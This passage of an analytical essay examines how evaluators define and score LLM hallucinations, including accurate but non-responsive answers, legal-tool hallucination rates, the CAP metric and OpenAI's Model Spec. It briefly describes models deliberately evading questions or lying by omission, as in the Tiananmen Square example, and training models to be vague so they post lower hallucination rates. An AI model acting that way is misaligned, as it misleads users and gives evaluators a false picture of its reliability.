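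They also merged "Partially Correct" into "Correct". Their example of a partly correct response states that officers generally have to give a reason but omits the relevant California law, and many lawyers would accept that as a start. But "Partially Correct" also covers a response with no false statements that "does not address the substance of the question". Answer D fits that description and "Irrelevant/Unhelpful" equally well. With a proper citation, it would be accurate if coded "Partially Correct" and incomplete if coded "Irrelevant/Unhelpful". Such cases may have been rare, since a fourth person who re-graded 48 responses agreed with the original final label 85.4% of the time.

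The final labels give these rates:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Incomplete or hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 35% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | 58% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | 79% |

(The rows don't all add up to 100%, and Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary from the researchers' own institute, puts Westlaw's hallucination rate at more than 34%.)

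Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI tie for first place when judged by hallucinations alone, and Westlaw's tool is last by a wide margin. If incomplete answers also count as failures, Lexis+ AI is still first, but Ask Practical Law AI drops to last, failing on about four queries in five. Ask Practical Law AI has a low hallucination rate largely because it seldom gives a complete answer. When incomplete responses are excluded, hallucinations make up roughly 46% of its responses, about the same as for Westlaw's tool and more than twice the figure for Lexis+ AI.

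Both patterns have ordinary explanations. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, so it often has no material to answer from. Westlaw's tool writes the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gives it more chances to include a false statement.

Later accounts tend to report only one of the numbers. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the hallucination rates from the study's chart as 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw and 43% for GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, and concludes that the legal tools substantially outperform GPT-4. But part of the Westlaw tool's advantage came from answering fewer queries than GPT-4, and Magesh and colleagues found that the answers it did give were not significantly more trustworthy.

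The number of "accurate" answers that were only partly correct is unknown, so the 65% for Lexis+ AI is an upper limit for a lawyer who needs a full answer. All three tools have probably changed a great deal since 2024, so the figures are more useful for learning about scoring than for deciding which tool to buy.

### Eight classes and no place for answer D

A finer scale doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, sort answers to open questions into eight classes by comparing them with a reference answer. The table applies the classes to one of their sample questions, "Name three cities in Europe", supposing that the reference answer is Paris, Rome and Madrid:

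| Class | Meaning | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same as the reference | Paris, Rome, Madrid |
| Equivalent | The same meaning in other words | The capitals of France, Italy and Spain |
| Alternative-correct | Different, but also correct | Vienna, Oslo, Lisbon |
| Overinclusive-valid | Correct, with true additions | Paris, Rome and Madrid, which are all capitals |
| Partial | Only part of what is required | Paris, Rome |
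| Overinclusive-invalid | Correct, with false additions | Paris, Rome, Madrid, Cairo |
| Invalid | Incorrect | Cairo, Lima, Tokyo |
| Contradictory | Contradicts the reference or the question's premise | There are no cities in Europe |

The classes run roughly from best to worst, with the first three treated as equally good. Unlike a right-or-wrong grade, they separate a correct answer with harmless extra detail, like answer G, from a correct answer with an invented addition.

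But the answer "Europe has more than 40 countries" would be true and name no city. It isn't partial, because it contains nothing that the question requires, and it contradicts neither the reference nor the premise. That leaves "invalid", which Yotkova and colleagues use for all remaining mistakes but define as "semantically incorrect". Answer D and an abstention would also go in this class, along with plausible falsehoods. The last class has a similar problem. The best reply to a question with a false premise is to reject the premise, but a grader who followed the definition literally would put that reply at the bottom of the scale.

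Human annotators used the classes to label answers from three older models, 999 from each. The class of partial answers turned out to matter most:

| Model | Partial | Invalid | Correct, if partial answers pass | Correct, if partial answers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73 | 91 | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 123 | 86% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 251 | 206 | 78% | 53% |

The last two columns count the first four classes as correct and differ only in how they treat partial answers. Qwen3-8B is ahead if partial answers count as correct, as they did in the legal study, and GPT-4o is ahead if they don't. The gap between those two models is small and could be an accident of labelling, since only one person labelled each answer, but the 25-point difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash is too big for that. The "invalid" column doesn't separate false answers from true ones that didn't address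 the question.

Yotkova and colleagues also propose an automatic score, CAP, which turns the reference and the answer into full statements with the help of the question. A small language model then estimates whether each statement entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither. For two statements *a* and *b*, let

*s*(*a* → *b*) = probability that *a* entails *b* + 0.30 × probability that *a* neither entails nor contradicts *b*.

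The score is then

CAP = 0.85 × *s*(reference → answer) + 0.15 × *s*(answer → reference).

If the small model makes no mistakes, answer D scores 0.30. "Revenue fell because a fire closed the Leeds plant" neither entails nor contradicts "Revenue fell by 15%", and the same is true in reverse, so both values of *s* are 0.30. A flat contradiction scores 0. CAP therefore gives a true answer to the wrong question more credit than a false answer to the right one, a distinction the eight classes do not make.

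The weights also penalize adding a harmless detail much more than leaving something out, which is the opposite of what Yotkova and colleagues intended. The reference entails a partial answer, so a partial answer scores 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.30, or about 0.90. A correct answer with a true addition entails the reference, but the reference does not entail the answer, so it scores only about 0.41. Yotkova and colleagues acknowledge this reversal, which also appears in the average scores on their human-labelled examples (0.78 for partial answers and 0.50 for those with true additions).

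This scoring penalizes correct alternatives most. "Vienna, Oslo, Lisbon" neither entails nor contradicts a reference that lists Paris, Rome and Madrid, so it scores 0.30, the same as answer D. The human-labelled examples in that class averaged 0.32. An evaluator who saw only a score of about 0.3 could not tell whether the model had given a good answer that was missing from the reference or had not answered the question.

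## Arguments for and against a separate category

Some researchers count accurate but non-responsive answers, such as answer D ("Revenue fell by 15%"), as hallucinations, alongside inventions such as the finance director in answer C. Others put accurate but non-responsive answers in a separate category.

### Four premises for separation

The case for a separate category has four premises:

1. Truth can fail while responsiveness holds, and the reverse.
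2. Evaluators check the two against different things.
3. The two failures may have different causes and need different remedies.
4. A rate that merges them hides which one has changed.

Nobody seriously disputes that an answer can be true without addressing the question, as answer D is. But many definitions already apply "hallucination" to both B and C, which are different kinds of failure, so D's difference from them doesn't by itself show that it needs a separate name.

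The difference in what evaluators check answers against matters more in practice. An evaluator needs only the company report to find the error in B, and only the question to see that D gives no cause. An evaluation that uses just one of them will miss one class of faults.

This division is less clear than it seems, because Liu and colleagues include the user's instructions in the reference world, the part of their definition that fixes what counts as true. Suppose a model replied, "You asked how much revenue fell. It fell by 15%." The first sentence is false, since the user asked why revenue fell, so the whole output is a hallucination under their definition. Answer D, which omits that sentence, is not a hallucination. This result is odd because the longer reply is more helpful, as it lets the user see at once what went wrong.

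### Beliefs, plans and ignored goals

For the premise about causes, the clearest statement comes from Liu and colleagues' discussion of agents, which are models that act in several steps, for example by clicking through a website. They distinguish three errors by comparing what an agent does with its "beliefs", meaning its internal picture of its surroundings. Their example is the payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel":

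- In a hallucination, the agent has an incorrect belief about the page. It tries to click a "Submit" button that isn't there.
- In a planning error, its beliefs are correct but it takes the wrong action. It might click "Confirm Payment" before filling in the card number.
- In an instruction-following error, its beliefs are correct but it ignores the goal. It might see both buttons perfectly well and describe the page to the user instead of paying.

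Only the "Submit" example is theirs; the other two illustrate their definitions. Their general point is that "error is about outputs; hallucination is about the implied world those outputs assume".

On this view, D looks like an instruction-following error. The model seems to have the right information about the company but to have given the wrong piece of it. But Liu and colleagues' general list of failures that people confuse with hallucination includes planning errors and incentive errors, not instruction-following errors. They mention instruction-following only when discussing agents, so they never say directly where an answer like D belongs.

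Researchers who study agents also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues describe another benchmark, MIRAGE-Bench, in which an agent's action is a hallucination if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, to what has happened so far, or to what the agent can observe. An agent that ignored its goal could count as hallucinating under that description.

A bigger difficulty is that evaluators see outputs and not beliefs. At least four different histories could lie behind answer D:

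- The model took "why" to mean "how much". It then had an incorrect belief about the request, which is closer to a hallucination than to an ignored goal.
- A search step fetched the table of revenue figures but not the passage about the fire, and the model gave the nearest thing it had.
- Training had rewarded replies that contain a definite figure over replies that admit to not knowing. Liu and colleagues would probably call this an incentive error.
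- The model had read everything correctly and simply gave the wrong part. Only this history clearly fits "correct beliefs, goal ignored".

The remedies differ accordingly. Liu and colleagues sort them by what they change. Better retrieval changes the information available to the model. Outside verifiers and training in abstention change how the model determines or expresses what is true, or which answers are rewarded. Other training improves its internal picture of the world. Better retrieval would help if the passage about the fire was missing, and training in abstention might turn D into answer F, "I don't know". A verifier that checks claims one at a time would not help, because D's only claim is true.

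That last point favours a separate category, since a popular remedy for false answers does nothing for D. But retrieval and abstention are also popular remedies for false answers, so the two lists of remedies overlap a good deal.

### How good the evidence about causes is

Liu and colleagues' position paper argues for its distinction but does not test it. Existing measurements are only indirectly relevant, because none isolates accurate answers to the wrong question. In *PRISM*, models' rankings on knowledge errors correlated weakly with their rankings on instruction errors, as we would expect if the causes differed. But its instruction items mostly tested length, language or format, and a small model trained to follow instructions improved more on knowledge errors than on instruction errors.

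The premise that different remedies require different categories may also be too broad. Kim and colleagues found that rewording the question helps with some confident falsehoods, while others need outside knowledge. Under that premise, researchers would have to split "hallucination" itself before they considered D.

Liu and colleagues accept that a single category can contain failures with different remedies. They argue that retrieval greatly reduces errors in factual question answering but barely helps when a model has to predict what a program will do or navigate a website. They still call all of these errors hallucinations because each involves a false claim about a reference world. They therefore leave out ignored instructions because these involve no false claim, a reason that would hold even if the remedies were identical.

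The premise about causes is plausible, but the evidence supports a weaker claim, that models good at avoiding false answers are not reliably good at following instructions.

### What a merged rate hides

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 questions before and after an update. Before the update, 12 answers contain a false claim and three are accurate but non-responsive. Afterwards, four contain a false claim and 11 are accurate but non-responsive. A rate that combines the two is 15% both times, so it doesn't show the change. A hospital would probably welcome the change, but a user who now gets nearly four times as many non-responsive answers might not.

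One can accept this and still call both kinds of error hallucinations. *HAD* and *PRISM* both count failures to follow instructions as hallucinations and report them separately from other types. The example shows that evaluators should publish two figures, but it doesn't settle what to call them.

Using separate names can also lead to lost information. Magesh and colleagues labeled incomplete answers separately in their study of legal research tools, and later accounts repeated the hallucination rates but left out the incomplete answers. People who want accurate non-answers to count as hallucinations can fairly argue that failures outside the well-known category tend to get less attention.

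### The user has no answer either way

The simplest argument for inclusion is that answers C and D both fail the user. Someone who asks why revenue fell and receives either answer still doesn't know why.

But some of these failures are worse than others. Suppose the user is writing a memo about the third quarter. After answer F, the user opens the report and finds the fire in a few minutes. After D, an attentive user does the same, but a hurried one writes a memo with a percentage and no explanation. After C, the user writes a memo blaming a merger that never happened. Only C gives the user a false belief about the company, and a reader of the memo may act on it.

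The argument also covers F, which leaves the user without an answer too. Li and colleagues' rule about unmet instructions could count F as a hallucination, but few people would describe "I don't know" that way. The argument supports a broad measure of failure, which evaluators don't have to call hallucination.

### What it implies to offer a statement as an answer

One could also argue that D fits the definitions that require a false claim. A statement made in reply to a question comes across as an answer to it. By replying "Revenue fell by 15%", the model therefore conveys that this figure answers the question. It doesn't, so the output conveys something false.

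Liu and colleagues' wording allows for this. They write in their introduction that a model hallucinates when its outputs "imply" false claims, but their formal definition covers claims "expressed" in the output. D expresses nothing false, and whether it implies something false is in dispute. When the output is an action, they do extract unstated claims. A click on "Submit" doesn't assert that the button exists, but they extract that claim from it. An evaluator could arguably extract "this is the cause" from a reply to "why" in the same way.

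One counterargument is that implications vary with the reader. On Grice's account, listeners work out what a speaker means from context, so two users could take D differently. One might conclude that the report gives no cause, and the other that the model misread the question. The Supreme Court held that what Bronston's reply implied was not enough to make it perjury, partly because a questioner can ask again.

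If every reply implies "this answers your question", then every non-responsive reply that looks like an answer contains a falsehood, even if everything it states is true. An evaluator who accepts this argument would again be counting false claims and non-responsive answers in a single rate.

The argument is much stronger for the reply about the July strike. "Workers at the Leeds plant went on strike in July" suggests that the strike reduced revenue, which is a specific falsehood about the company. An evaluator can use the question to write out this implied claim and check it against the report like any other. The only false implication every reader would take from D is about the reply itself. It seems reasonable to count the strike reply as false and D as non-responsive, but evaluators must then read replies together with questions, and many don't.

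### Flattering definitions and blurred lines

If accurate non-answers don't count as hallucinations, a company that sells a language model can lower the model's hallucination rate by training it to be vague. Under this narrow definition, the imaginary legal tool that answers every query with *Brown v. Board of Education* would have a hallucination rate of zero.

A broad definition prevents that trick but lets a company lower its hallucination rate without reducing false claims. Suppose that 10 answers in 100 contain a false claim and 20 others are accurate but break a formatting instruction, so the broad rate is 30%. If the company fixes only the formatting, the rate drops to 10%. It can then truthfully advertise two-thirds fewer hallucinations, although 10 answers in 100 still contain a false claim. Sellers will choose whichever definition suits them, so the better protection is to require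 them to state their definition and publish a separate rate for each type of error.

The remaining argument for inclusion is that no clear line separates a poor answer from a non-answer. Consider these replies to the question about revenue:

- "Events in the quarter reduced revenue." (This is answer E.)
- "A problem at one of the plants reduced revenue."
- "An accident at the Leeds plant reduced revenue."
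- "A fire at the Leeds plant reduced revenue."

If the only possible causes are a fire, a strike and weak demand, the reply about a problem rules out weak demand and is a partial answer. The reply about an accident also rules out a strike, leaving only a fire, so it is technically a complete answer. But it never mentions a fire, and many users would want to know what happened. Reasonable evaluators will disagree about which replies to pass.

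The observation is correct, but merging the categories doesn't remove the problem. An evaluator who counts vague answers as hallucinations still has to decide how vague is too vague. That uncertain boundary now separates good answers from hallucinations, where a mistake distorts the score more. The judge models in FACTS Grounding missed most of the answers that people had marked as failing the request. A hallucination rate based on verdicts like those would include their errors.

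Truth has borderline cases too. If the plant had closed for 33 days, some graders would accept "five weeks" and others would not, but we still distinguish true claims from false ones despite such cases.

### OpenAI's rules on evasion

Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and these show how a company compares evasive answers with false ones. The documents describe intentions and don't measure what the models do.

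In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes "lying by commission", where the model makes an intentionally untrue statement, from "lying by omission", where it deliberately withholds something that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. Both come under the heading "Do not lie", a default that explicit instructions can override.

Two of OpenAI's examples are close to accurate non-answers. In one, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. The model describes the square's monuments, the declaration of the People's Republic there in 1949, and its use for parades, but doesn't mention the protests and killings of 1989. OpenAI marks this as a violation because it "evades the point of the question", and also treats a flat refusal to discuss the subject as a violation. The evasive reply arguably does answer the question as worded, so whether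 it is a violation depends on what OpenAI assumes the user wanted to know.

In the other example, a business using the model has told it to give only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. Three replies are possible:

| Reply | OpenAI's verdict |
|---|---|
| Says that it can't answer in miles, then gives about 150 million kilometres | Acceptable |
| Gives about 150 million kilometres and nothing else | Violation, because it misleads the user |
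| Declines to help | Violation, because it isn't helpful |

The first two replies contain the same true figure and differ only in whether the user learns that something is missing. By the same reasoning, "I couldn't find the cause, but revenue fell by 15%" would be better than answer D. This gives some support to the argument about implication, since OpenAI treats a true statement as misleading, though not as false, when the model offers it without comment in place of what the user asked for.

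OpenAI also ranks the outcomes when a model has confidential instructions to protect. A good answer is best, followed by a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission and, last, revealing the secret. A deliberately evasive answer is therefore worse than an open refusal but better than a falsehood. OpenAI expects prompts that create this situation to be extremely rare in normal use, but the order would make sense more generally.

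A second ranking, for questions where the model may be uncertain, puts right answers first, then no answer, then hedged errors, and confident errors last. It has no obvious place for a true answer to a different question. If D was a deliberate evasion, the first ranking covers it, but if the model misread "why", neither ranking does. An evaluator usually can't tell which happened, so a rule about deliberate omission is hard to turn into a score.

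Abstentions don't always rank in the middle either. In an example about a difficult mathematics problem, OpenAI marks "This question is too hard for me" as a violation, just like a confident wrong solution, but treats an admission of failure after real attempts as a minor issue. Answer F, from a model that had access to the report, is closer to "This question is too hard for me."

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, and five underlying values now organise the guidance, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the value of honesty and transparency requires a model to be truthful about its knowledge, its actions and its doubts. A separate value, faithfulness to human intent, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it, not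 agreement with a source. A model that states a guess as a fact falls short on honesty. One that gives a size when the user wanted a cause falls short on faithfulness to intent, and if it is hiding the cause, it falls short on both. This arrangement is closer to having separate categories than to having one merged category.

The older examples are probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants, although individual ones may have changed. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and judged the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. Mowshowitz also reports that, if a question is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities where it can. A model that was unsure whether the user wanted the size or the cause of a fall in revenue could reply, "Revenue fell by 15% after a fire closed the Leeds plant." That would prevent some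 answers like D, but replies would be longer and contain more claims that could be wrong.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which emphasises character and virtue. The difference matters for evasive answers, because a rule against false statements may not cover misleading true ones, while an honest person would try to avoid both.

### Separate labels with one pass mark

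A compromise is to label truth and responsiveness separately and pass an answer only if it succeeds on both, as FACTS Grounding does. A developer then can't raise the score by making a model evasive, and D fails without having to be called a hallucination.

The cost is that a single score again conceals the cause. If a model passes on 80% of questions, false claims might account for all of the failures or for none of them. An evaluator can fix this by publishing two more numbers. Let *p* be the share of answers that pass, *u* the share with an untrue or unsupported claim, and *n* the share that don't respond to the question. Then

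share that fail both ways = *u* + *n* − (1 − *p*).

With *p* at 80%, *u* at 12% and *n* at 11%, 3% of the answers fail both ways. So 9% are responsive but false, and 8% are accurate but non-responsive. A reader can also calculate that 89% of the answers respond to the question, and that about one in ten of those is false. This last figure may be the most useful one for someone who will notice and discard an irrelevant reply.

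A joint pass mark has another drawback, which those extra numbers don't remove. Answers C, D and F all fail, so an invented merger, a misplaced percentage and an "I don't know" get the same score. This recreates the incentive to guess that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* criticises in ordinary benchmarks. A separate label for abstentions, with a smaller penalty or none, would reduce that incentive.

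### Verdicts on the seven answers

The table applies five definitions of hallucination to the company example. "Unfaithful" means the answer contains something the report doesn't support, and "confidently wrong" means the answer is incorrect and expresses no doubt. A question mark shows that a reasonable evaluator could reach the opposite verdict.

| Answer | Unfaithful to the source | Factually false | Fabricated | Confidently wrong | Failing the instruction |
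|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fire, five weeks) | No? | No | No | No | No |
| B (fire, five days) | Yes | Yes | No? | Yes | No? |
| C (Tom Hale and the merger) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? |
| D (fell by 15%) | No? | No? | No | No? | Yes |
| E (events in the quarter) | No? | No? | No | No? | Yes? |
| F ("I don't know") | No | No | No | No | Yes? |
| G (north of England) | Yes? | No | No | No | No |

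Two evaluators could both report a hallucination rate of three in seven without counting any of the same answers. One who checks against the source would count B, C and G, while one who checks against the instruction would count D, E and F.

Answers A and E are open to dispute in the source column because, read with the question, they concern what caused the fall in revenue, and the report says only that revenue fell "after" the fire. Most readers would accept the inference, but a strict reader might not. The entry for G depends on whether the evaluator allows common knowledge that isn't in the report. Depending on how strictly the evaluator judges the disputed cells in that column, from two to six of the seven answers are hallucinations.

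D and E are doubtful under "factually false" because offering a statement as an answer arguably implies that it answers the question. Anyone who accepts that argument should also change the verdicts on D and E in the source column. The difficulty under "confidently wrong" is more practical, because a grader may have no other class for them.

If the five days are a garbled version of the five weeks, B is not a fabrication. But nothing in the report supports a five-day closure, so one could call that detail invented.

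In the last column, B and C both name a cause, as the user asked, so they pass if the instruction was only to explain the fall. They fail if the instruction also implied that the explanation should be correct, or if the evaluator follows Li and colleagues' basic rule and fails every response outside the acceptable set. E fails for most evaluators because it is too vague to be useful, though a philosopher such as Braun might count it as a correct answer. F would be a proper response if the report didn't include the cause. Since the report mentions the fire, the only reason to pass F is a policy of never counting abstentions as hallucinations, which an evaluator might adopt to avoid encouraging guesses.
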